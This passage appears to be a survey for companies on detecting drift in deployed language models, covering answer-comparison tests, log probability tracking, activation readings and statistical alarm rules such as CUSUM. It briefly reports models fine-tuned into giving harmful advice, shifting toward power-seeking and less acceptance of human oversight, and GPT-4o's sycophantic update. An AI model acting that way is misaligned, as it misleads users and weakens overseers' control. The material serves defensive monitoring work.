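Some of GPT-3.5's improvement is also questionable. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion, and the researchers graded the first answer. In June it reasoned first, so its score could rise without any improvement in its arithmetic. Answer length and the position of the final answer are easy to record, and a company that plots them beside its task score has a better chance of explaining a sudden change in that score.

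### Comparing the wording of whole answers

A right-or-wrong label leaves out nearly everything in an answer, including its wording. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the wording. Its test takes two sets of answers to the same prompts and checks whether both come from the same distribution, meaning that any given answer is as likely from one source as from the other. The two sets might come from a provider's service and a trusted copy of the model, or from one service on different dates.

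The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. If each word is one token, "Your refund is on its way" and "Your refund is being processed" match in the first three positions. The test statistic is then

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the model has not changed, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the result is close to zero. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the result to see how far from zero it can be by chance.

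Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Some altered versions had compressed weights, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alteration, but it did much worse on the mildest compression. It also detected fine-tuning on programming examples more than half the time, although the prompts were only Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.

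In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services' answers differed more from those of the published weights than a different model's would have. When the difference is smaller, the test cannot show whether the answers are worse, better or just differently worded.

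An auditor who can run a copy of the model can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025). The test takes one answer to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Customers of a closed model cannot use this test because they have no copy.

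### Log probability tracking

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a probability. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (*log probabilities*) together with the reply. Chauvin and colleagues introduced a way to monitor these in December 2025. It works as follows:

1. Send the service the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
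2. Repeat this several times in each of the two periods. In the benchmark tests, the researchers used ten replies per period.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic.
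5. Shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate the statistic. The share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one is the p-value. This is a *permutation test*.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first period and −0.62, −1.10 and −3.08 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, so the statistic, their mean, is 0.10. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.10, the p-value is 0.3%, and the monitor reports a change.

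In this example, the top token's probability fell from about 61% to 54%. A monitor that recorded only the chosen tokens would need about 800 replies from each period to detect that fall 80% of the time. Log probabilities measure the fall directly, with only small fluctuations from batching, so ten replies can be enough.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to compare how well methods detect small changes. It makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one ordinary chat conversation per step. Others have had about a thousandth or more of their weights removed, or random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied it to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions.

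They scored each method by its *AUC*, the chance that a comparison involving a changed model gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original model with itself. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The costs below assume a monitor sends every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
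| Algebra questions from MMLU | Accuracy on each of 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The difference in cost is clear, but the difference in overall detection between log probabilities and algebra questions is not, since their intervals overlap heavily. Log probability tracking has a clearer advantage on the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when a model had lost about a thousandth of its weights, while the algebra questions needed a loss of about a sixteenth and model equality testing needed about half.

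Unlike an ordinary task score, the algebra test also averages the absolute difference in accuracy on each question, so gains on some questions don't cancel losses on others, as they can in the chatbot's daily share of acceptable answers. The company could make its existing probe set more sensitive to change by adding this comparison, but it would then also get alarms for harmless changes in which questions the chatbot answers well.

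The score of 0.670 for model equality testing is compatible with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues found. They tested compression and watermarks, while TinyChange includes many much smaller changes.

All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one Qwen model, LoRA changed the weights about 250 to 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning with the same number of steps. Kaplan also used LoRA to produce his harmful models, but he trained for two passes over 6,000 examples, with a learning rate 40 times as high. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that log probability tracking would miss changes like his.

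AUC is also a limited guide for a monitor because it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including ones that would cause constant false alarms. A monitor that runs hourly and is allowed one false alarm a year needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 8,800, and two methods with the same AUC can perform very differently at that rate.

### The 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services by comparing each window of 24 hourly readings with the adjacent window. They flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, rather than relying on the permutation test. A statistic of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 suspected changes were therefore large shifts in these probabilities, and the live results do not show how often providers make changes as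 small as those in TinyChange.

The 37 changes affected 29 services, at a rate of nearly one per service per year. Nobody outside the providers knows what caused them. One was probably trivial. On a service from the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. The researchers suggest using the method as a cheap first check and investigating more fully when it raises an alarm. The company could respond to an alarm by running several thousand scored questions instead of its usual 200.

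A service can change even if the first token of its answers stays steady. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting how they begin. A monitor that is sensitive to changes in the model can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, a monitor that sends one request an hour has about an 18% chance of encountering it on a given day.

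Access also limits which signals a monitor can use. Of 710 services that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 returned log probabilities. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, so requests for a single token no longer worked there.

### Detecting small changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026) describes a method for services that return only text. The method uses what the paper calls *border inputs*, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

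A model gives each token a score, z, and converts the scores to probabilities using the temperature, T. For two tokens A and B,

probability of A / probability of B = e^((z_A − z_B)/T)

Suppose two tokens, A and B, are the only serious candidates and have equal scores. They then have the same probability at any temperature. If an update raises A's score by 0.01, A's probability rises from 50% to only 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to above 99.99% at a temperature of 0.001.

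Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect on an ordinary prompt, because the leading token wins every time both before and after the update. For a small change in the weights, the paper derives a signal-to-noise ratio that amounts to

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = variance of the score changes / T²

where the variance weights each token by its probability. When one token has nearly all the probability, the variance shrinks to zero faster than T² does, and the change becomes undetectable. When two tokens are tied and the update moves their scores by different amounts, the variance stays above zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls.

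Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and batching make near-ties behave like ties. To find near-ties, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three new samples per prompt and measures how far the token shares have moved from the reference.

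Using five prompts protects against false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely and the samples are independent, an unchanged prompt will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method scored 0.87 even on models with a single step of fine-tuning. The $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, while the $0.14 for log probability tracking pays for one, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

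The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which on January 29 had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. This shows that the method works on a live service, but replacing a whole model is a very large change. The trial did not similarly confirm that the method detects small changes, and it did not count the changes it missed.

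A border input is also better for detecting a change than for tracking its growth. Once the model always outputs the same token for that input, further drift in the same direction doesn't change the output. A company that wanted to track gradual drift would have to keep finding new border inputs.

### A test that tolerates small changes

A company that accepts routine updates may not want an alarm for every one. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that measures only a chosen behaviour and does not flag changes below a set size.

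The auditor gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier pairs of scores, then places an imaginary bet on how the next pair will differ. If b is the original model's score, b′ the current model's and φ the network's function, each prompt multiplies the bettor's money by

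(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The bettor starts with 1 unit, and the test reports a change when the total reaches 20. If the behaviour has not changed by more than the tolerance ε, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. When ε is 0.05, the bettor loses about 5% of its money on every prompt, so its total grows only if its bets gain more than that.

To evaluate a strict test with no tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. On Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

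They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as classification and writing code, and checked whether its toxicity had changed. Average toxicity rose, though all the versions scored only about 0.07 to 0.11. With the tolerance set at 0.0038, the difference that a change of sampling settings had produced, the test flagged all five versions in every run. Detection became rarer, as it should, when the researchers raised the tolerance towards each version's true distance from the original. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, more so than the one included as an "uncensored" reference.

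The change in the translation experiment was easier to detect. Adding worked examples to the prompt had raised Llama 3's average score on BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at the difference this made to the translations, then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts, which confirms that it can tolerate a small change and detect a large one. The detected change was an improvement, so a company would still need to check the scores before treating an alarm as bad news.

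The tolerance makes this test more useful than log probability tracking for deciding whether to intervene, but the test needs hundreds of scored answers instead of ten single tokens, and it depends on a scorer that measures the behaviour well. The test can miss a fault that appears only after a rare trigger. The tolerance is a distance between score distributions, which is harder to explain to a manager than "5 points more toxic". The most practical approach is probably to base the tolerance on a change that the company already accepts, as in the translation example.

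### Readings from inside the model

Anyone who runs the model can also look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Kaplan describes two methods that use activations to track character traits: persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) and trait-space monitoring (Nghiem and colleagues, 2026). Both start with responses that show a trait, such as power-seeking, and responses that don't. They find the direction in which the two groups' activations differ, then measure how far a fine-tuned model's activations have moved in that direction.

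Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor using four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested it on three others. It separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. But it detected significant drift at about the point in training when the models' answers became measurably worse, so it gave little advance warning in those tests.

Kaplan found a case where drift was much clearer in internal readings than in answers. He applied the trait monitor to the Qwen models he had trained on different shares of harmful medical advice. At 25, 50 and 75% harmful advice, the power-seeking reading had moved 20, 49 and 71% of the way to its value at 100%. The models' answers had shown no detectable drift at these levels until he switched off their reasoning. A customer without access to the activations could also run that test.

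A change in a reading can be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful advice moved it beyond that. Yet the model trained on correct advice was no less willing to decline extra resources. An alarm based on this reading would have signalled power-seeking even though the relevant behaviour had not got worse.

An alarm would have been partly justified, because training on correct advice had also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. Compared with the unmodified models, Llama's refusal rate on these requests was 19 points lower after this training, and Qwen's with reasoning off was 31 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and labels them exploratory, but they suggest that the internal reading responded to a broader change in the model than its name implies.

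He therefore advises comparing a model with a second one trained in the same way on harmless data. A company that does its own fine-tuning can do this, though this requires another training run. It also needs repeat runs to measure the noise, because training twice on the same data changed some readings by up to about 20% of the full shift. Choosing different test prompts changed them by only 1 to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would make the readings look far more precise than they are.

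### Signals from ordinary use

A company can collect several signals without scoring any answers, including answer length and how often the system fails to finish. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen almost never used up its token allowance before answering. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. The rate rose sharply after either kind of fine-tuning, but the difference between the two was too small to tell them apart.

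Changes in subject matter are harder to count. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the baseline texts into clusters. They then assign each new text to the nearest cluster and measure how much the clusters' shares have changed. In their tests on news posts, comments and food reviews, sensitivity improved little beyond six to ten clusters. Four of the five researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring platform that uses the method.

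A growing cluster of customers' messages about refunds would suggest that demand had changed. The company could also cluster the chatbot's answers to its fixed probe set, where a shift would suggest that the system had changed. But a correct answer about refunds and an incorrect one could easily fall into the same cluster.

Complaints are closer to what the company cares about, and when there are many of them, they can reveal a small change. Suppose the chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a day and 0.2% of them lead to a complaint. That is 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 if customers complain independently. A fault that causes 30 more a day would stand out, though it leads to a complaint in only 0.06% of conversations. Real complaint counts vary more than this, because customers also react to prices, outages and news reports.

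Customers also tend not to complain about a fault they like. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations looked good before the release, and users seemed to like the new version in small trials. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy.

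The testers' impressions were weak evidence by the usual statistical standards, because they came from a few people and had no error rate. But the other signals did not measure the behaviour that had changed, so making them more precise would not have helped. A company can follow up impressions like these by writing new probe questions to check whether the testers were right.

### How an overall score hides a change in one behaviour

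A company that measures sycophancy can still miss a change if it averages the sycophancy score with other scores. If the average covers 20 equally weighted scores, a 20-point drop in the sycophancy score lowers it by only one point.

This happened in Kaplan's preliminary run on seven types of behaviour. For the Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so he could not conclude that anything had changed. The overall score did not show the 18-point fall in self-interest answers or a borderline fall of about 16 points in acceptance of human oversight.

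Averaging scores makes a change in only one of them harder to detect, because it shrinks the change more than the noise. Suppose a monitor averages k scores with equal and independent noise, and only one of them changes. The average moves 1/k as far as that score, but its standard error is 1/√k of a single score's. With seven scores, the change has to be √7, or about 2.6, times as large to be detected as reliably in the average as in the score itself.

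Checking seven scores separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The company can bring this back to 5% by using a rate of about 0.7% for each score, which raises each detection limit by about a quarter. That is a much smaller increase than relying on the average, which can detect a change in a single behaviour only if it is 2.6 times as large. The average is still worth plotting because it is more sensitive when all seven behaviours get slightly worse together.

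Splitting a fixed number of questions into more categories leaves fewer in each. In the reported breakdown by type, Kaplan's preliminary run had only about 25 self-interest questions, counting paraphrases, so it could detect only large shifts in any one behaviour.

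## How alarm rules accumulate evidence of a slow change

Once the company has a signal, it needs a rule for when the readings justify an alarm. Its current rule raises an alarm whenever 86% or fewer of the day's answers are acceptable, regardless of the readings on earlier days. Manufacturers have the same problem with machines that wear out gradually. Since the 1920s, statisticians have developed rules for manufacturers whose false alarm rates and detection delays are easy to calculate.

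### Judging each day alone

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the oldest of these rules. A *Shewhart chart* plots each reading and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors above and below the baseline. The chatbot's standard error is 2.1 points, so its limits would be 83.7% and 96.3%.

The *average run length* is the expected number of periods before an alarm. When nothing has changed, it measures how rare false alarms are. With limits at three standard errors, it is 370 days, compared with about 25 days for the company's 86% alarm.

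The wide limits make the chart slow to detect a small fall. Suppose the true share drops by one standard error, to 87.9%, and stays there. Each day's reading then has a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits, so the alarm takes 44 days on average and more than 100 days in one case out of ten. The average of 44 readings has a standard error of 0.3 points, which would make a 2.1-point fall obvious. The chart takes so long because it never combines readings, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call "information loss". They also note that its main strength is that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a better chance of detecting a change on the day it happens.

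Someone watching the plot might also react to seven readings in a row on the same side of the baseline, but an unchanged system produces such a run by chance about once every 127 days. Adding such rules to a Shewhart chart detects changes sooner but makes false alarms much more common, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook.

### Moving averages and cumulative sums

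In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed plotting an *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) instead of the readings themselves:

today's average = λ × today's reading + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

The average starts at the baseline, and λ sets how quickly older readings lose weight. With λ = 0.2, today's reading has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. Once the average has run for a few weeks, its standard error is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single reading, or one-third for this λ. The company can therefore put the lower limit at about 87.9% instead of 83.7% and still get fewer false alarms.

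The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

today's sum = the larger of 0 and [yesterday's sum + (baseline − today's reading)/σ − k]

Here σ is the standard error of a reading, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift that the company wants to detect, measured in standard errors. It pulls the sum back towards zero while the system is unchanged. The sum cannot go below zero, so a good month cannot make it negative and delay the alarm for a later fall. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises.

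The table works through ten days of invented readings for the chatbot, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Reading | Fall from baseline, in standard errors | After subtracting 0.5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | −0.48 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 88.5% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 90.5% | −0.24 | −0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 86.5% | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.55 |
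| 7 | 89.5% | 0.24 | −0.26 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 86.5% | 1.67 | 1.17 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 87.5% | 1.19 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.07 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, although no reading was low enough to set off even the company's 86% alarm. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so the fall probably began around day 4. The readings since then average 87.4%, which gives an estimated fall of 2.6 points. This estimate tends to be too high for a sudden fall, because the alarm is most likely to sound after a run of readings that are low by chance. In a steady decline, the share may already be below 87.4%.

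### Average run lengths compared

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for all three rules, assuming independent readings, normally distributed noise and an exactly known baseline. Each rule in the table can trigger an alarm for either a rise or a fall.

| Shift in standard errors | Approximate shift for the chatbot | Shewhart chart | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
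|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 155 days | 40 days | 38 days |
| 1 | 2 points | 44 days | 10.4 days | 10.4 days |
| 2 | 4 points | 6.3 days | 3.7 days | 4.0 days |
| 3 | 6 points | 2.0 days | 2.4 days | 2.6 days |

The EWMA and the CUSUM detect a fall of one standard error four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though they give fewer false alarms. Choosing between the EWMA and the CUSUM makes little difference here. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many quality engineers run one alongside a CUSUM.

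Every rule is still slow to detect very small shifts. For a shift of a quarter of a standard error, or about half a point for the chatbot, the statistics software company JMP gives average delays of 281 days with a Shewhart chart and 139 days with the same CUSUM.

Run lengths vary widely around these averages. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a software package that calculates run lengths, includes a one-sided CUSUM with h = 3, whose false alarms come about 118 periods apart on average. On an unchanged system, 5% of runs end in a false alarm within 9 periods, half within about 82, and 5% last beyond 345. So a false alarm in the first two weeks doesn't prove that the company chose the wrong threshold.

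After repairing a fault, the company can restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero to make the monitor more sensitive for a while in case the repair failed. If a shift of one standard error is present from the start, this reduces the average detection delay from 10.4 days to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430.

Researchers have also proposed smoothing the EWMA a second or third time. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, a 2021 paper, finds that the extra smoothing is not worth the effort. It can look good when the change is present from the first reading, but a plain EWMA with a suitable λ is clearly faster when the change comes after the monitor has been running for some time, which is nearly always the case for a company watching for drift.

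### Fewer false alarms for a longer delay

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Lorden worked out how good this trade-off can be for a sudden, lasting change. He judged each rule by its worst-case average delay, which assumes the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the sum is at zero.

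If A is the average interval between false alarms and false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

delay = ln A / I

where I is the information that each period carries about the change. To calculate I, take the probability of a reading if the system has changed and divide it by the probability if it hasn't. I is the average logarithm of this ratio for readings taken after the change. With bell-curve noise, a fall of δ standard errors gives I = δ²/2.

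Lorden showed that the CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that no rule with at least the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case average delay than a slightly modified CUSUM (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022). This result requires independent readings and a change whose size the designer knows in advance, so it doesn't guarantee that a CUSUM is the best rule for a ramp.

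The formula shows that making false alarms rarer adds little delay. With A at 465 days, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 54%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an A of about 7,100 days. For a fall of one standard error, where I is 0.5, the extra delay is 2 × ln(7,100/465), or about 5.5 days. Halving the size of the fall has a much larger effect, making the delay four times as long.

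The formula is only approximate at practical false-alarm rates. One side of the CUSUM in the table, which detects only falls, gives a false alarm about every 930 days. For a fall of one standard error, the formula predicts a delay of 13.7 days, but the published figure is 10.4. The formula overestimates the delay because it assumes a threshold of ln A, which is higher than necessary for that false-alarm interval.

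Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated shift of a tenth of a standard error, beginning at reading 500. With one threshold, the CUSUM detected the shift after 60 readings, which was lucky because the expected delay with that threshold is about 250 readings. Halving the threshold produced a false alarm at reading 112.

### How long a ramp can run

In a steady ramp, the first days carry almost no information because the fall is still tiny. Suppose the share falls by r standard errors a day. On day i the total fall is ri, so that day's information is r²i²/2. Adding this up over n days gives approximately r²n³/6. If an alarm needs total information of ln A, as it does for a sudden change, then

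delay ≈ (6 ln A / r²)^(1/3)

With A = 1,000 days, a ramp of 0.05 standard errors a day takes about 25 days to detect, by which time the fall is about 1.3 standard errors. A ramp of 0.025 standard errors a day takes about 40 days, and the fall is then about 1.0 standard errors. A slower drift therefore takes longer to detect but has caused a smaller fall by the time of the alarm.

In the earlier example, a chatbot's share fell by 0.1 points a day and took 60 days to reach the 6-point detection limit of a single day's comparison. The share fell by about 0.048 standard errors a day, so the formula gives a detection delay of about 26 days, by which time the share would have fallen 2.6 points.

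This formula is a heuristic because it assumes independent noise and a known starting date, slope and baseline. Knoth's manual reprints published run lengths against which to check it. The table compares the formula with three one-sided CUSUMs, each with a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 periods. None of the CUSUMs uses the slope or the starting date, although the drift begins when monitoring does.

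| Drift per day, in standard errors | Formula | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 days | 15 days | 15 days | 14 days |
| 0.05 | 26 days | 23 days | 22 days | 23 days |
| 0.01 | 76 days | 57 days | 62 days | 69 days |
| 0.005 | 121 days | 87 days | 99 days | 112 days |
| 0.001 | 355 days | 231 days | 275 days | 317 days |

The formula predicts the general pattern well but gives delays that are 7 to 54% too long, for much the same reason as with a sudden change. It is better used for rough planning than as a lower limit on any monitor's delay. Gan's 1992 figures, which Knoth also reprints, are similar, with delays of 21 days at a slope of 0.05 and 52 days at 0.01 for a CUSUM with k = 0.25. At the slowest slope in the table, some alarms are false alarms that happen to come during a drift, because an unchanged system would also set off an alarm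 within 231 days about 12% of the time.

A one-sided Shewhart chart, which judges each day alone, would take much longer. With a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days, it would need about 33 days at a slope of 0.05 and about 100 days at 0.01.

The best length of memory depends on how fast the change is. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) compared several kinds of chart, and Knoth reprints its figures for three EWMAs with the same false-alarm interval. At a slope of 0.01, the delay was 54 days with λ = 0.133, the longer memory, and 71 days with λ = 0.5. At a slope of 1, which is close to a sudden change, the delays were 3.6 days with λ = 0.133 and 3.1 days with λ = 0.5. A company that doesn't know which kind of change to expect should choose a long memory, because it would detect a slow change more than two weeks earlier and a fast one only half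 a day later.

A monitor could also use a rule designed for ramps. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation from Virginia Tech, develops a chart that searches over possible starting dates and slopes and compares the best-fitting ramp with no change. The chart needs no tuning parameters like k or λ, and when it raises an alarm, it also estimates when the drift began and how fast it is. Engineers can use the estimated starting date to decide which updates to examine first.

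Asking more questions speeds up detection less for a ramp than for a sudden change. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error of a reading and so doubles r. This cuts the delay by a factor of 4 for a sudden fall, but only by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, for a ramp. With 800 questions a day instead of 200, the company would take about 17 days instead of 26 to detect the fall of 0.1 points a day.

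### Why repeated significance tests fail

A company may run an ordinary significance test every day and raise an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If the system has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 79% after thirty days.

Pooling all the readings so far before each test reduces the risk of false alarms from repeated testing, because successive tests then share most of their data, but it doesn't eliminate that risk. Testing after each of ten equal batches still gives about a 19% chance of a false alarm, and the chance approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

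The glide tutorial that simulated an assistant with a rising rate of invented answers also shows that repeated testing can raise false alarms when nothing changes. In one simulation, the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, and the alarm was meant to sound only above 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. In the simulation with a real drift, the weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, but the drift began only after week 15. Comparing methods only by which sounded first would have favored the weekly intervals because of an alarm unrelated to the drift.

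A CUSUM also gives a false alarm eventually, but the company can choose in advance how long that takes on average. It can't do this by running repeated 5% tests without adjusting for the repetition.

### Monitoring that stays valid at every look

*Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company looks at the results. The behavioural shift test by Richter and colleagues is one of them, and a simpler series of bets shows what the guarantee costs. Suppose someone starts with 1 unit and bets that the chatbot's true share has fallen from 90% to 88%. Each acceptable answer multiplies the money by 0.88/0.90, and each unacceptable answer multiplies it by 0.12/0.10. If the true share is still 90%, the average multiplier is

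0.90 × (0.88/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.12/0.10) = 1

so the bettor can't expect to make a profit. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, as in the behavioural shift test.

If the share is 88% from the start, the total typically reaches 20 after about seven days at 200 questions a day. But while the share stays at 90%, the bettor steadily loses money, and after thirty days the total is typically about 6 millionths of a unit. A fall to 88% at that point would take about 36 days to detect instead of seven, because the bettor first has to win back the losses.

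The logarithm of the bettor's money is a running sum, much like a CUSUM that never resets to zero. Resetting removes the accumulated losses, so the CUSUM detects a change faster, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. Practical anytime-valid methods adjust the bets to reduce the losses, but they are still somewhat slower because their guarantee is stronger.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) applied this approach to deployed machine-learning models. They argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes in the data, and that continuous checking should not increase its false-alarm rate. Their method tracks a model's error rate with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true error rate with a stated probability. It raises an alarm only when the error rate in deployment is significantly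 higher than the rate on the original data.

Confidence sequences can also limit how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance that one ever occurs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies such a method to the same problem. As with Lorden's formula, the method's expected delay is longer for smaller increases in the error rate, which do less harm per day.

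*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the need for human labels by adding automatic scores. It tests whether the average error rate since monitoring began is too high. That average is a reasonable measure of total harm, but a long stable period dilutes a recent drift. If the chatbot holds steady for 30 days and then loses 0.1 points a day, its share is down by 3 points on day 60, while the average since day 1 is down by only 0.8. The company could start a new average every month, but it would have to divide its permitted chance of a false alarm among the months.

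The tutorial from glide uses this method. In the simulation without drift, the anytime-valid monitor gave no false alarms in 50 weeks. It took 23 weeks to detect the gradual drift, even at a confidence level of 70%, which allows up to a 30% chance of a false alarm at some point. The tutorial doesn't simulate a sudden change, but the width of its intervals allows a rough estimate of how long detecting one would take. If the rate had jumped straight from 28% to its final 63% after week 15, the same monitor would probably have raised an alarm about six to nine weeks later.

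A CUSUM would probably have detected the gradual drift in about 11 weeks, when the rate was near 40%. This estimate uses the run lengths in Knoth's manual, a false-alarm interval of 1,730 weeks and weekly noise of about 8 points. It assumes the company knows the normal rate is exactly 28% and counts any rise above that as drift, whereas the anytime-valid monitor tests against a limit of 30%. If the company is wrong about the normal rate or the noise, or if errors persist from week to week, the CUSUM could give false alarms far more often than every 1,730 weeks.

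The company should choose a guarantee based on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only prompts an engineer to run a few thousand more questions, an occasional false one is tolerable and the CUSUM's speed matters more. If it automatically withdraws the chatbot or triggers a report to a regulator, a strict limit on the chance of any false alarm may justify several weeks of delay.

### Watching many signals at once

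A company that monitors 50 independent signals, each with a CUSUM whose false-alarm interval is 465 days, will get a false alarm about every nine days. To restore an overall interval of 465 days, it would have to set each CUSUM's interval to about 23,000 days. If the signals tend to move together, their false alarms will coincide more often, and this correction will be stricter than necessary.

The added delay is moderate because it depends on the logarithm of the interval. By the formula for a sudden change, a fall of one standard error in one signal takes about eight days longer to detect. For a ramp, the delay increases by only about 18%. So when a company adds signals, the more serious danger is that it leaves the thresholds unchanged and its engineers learn to ignore the alarms.

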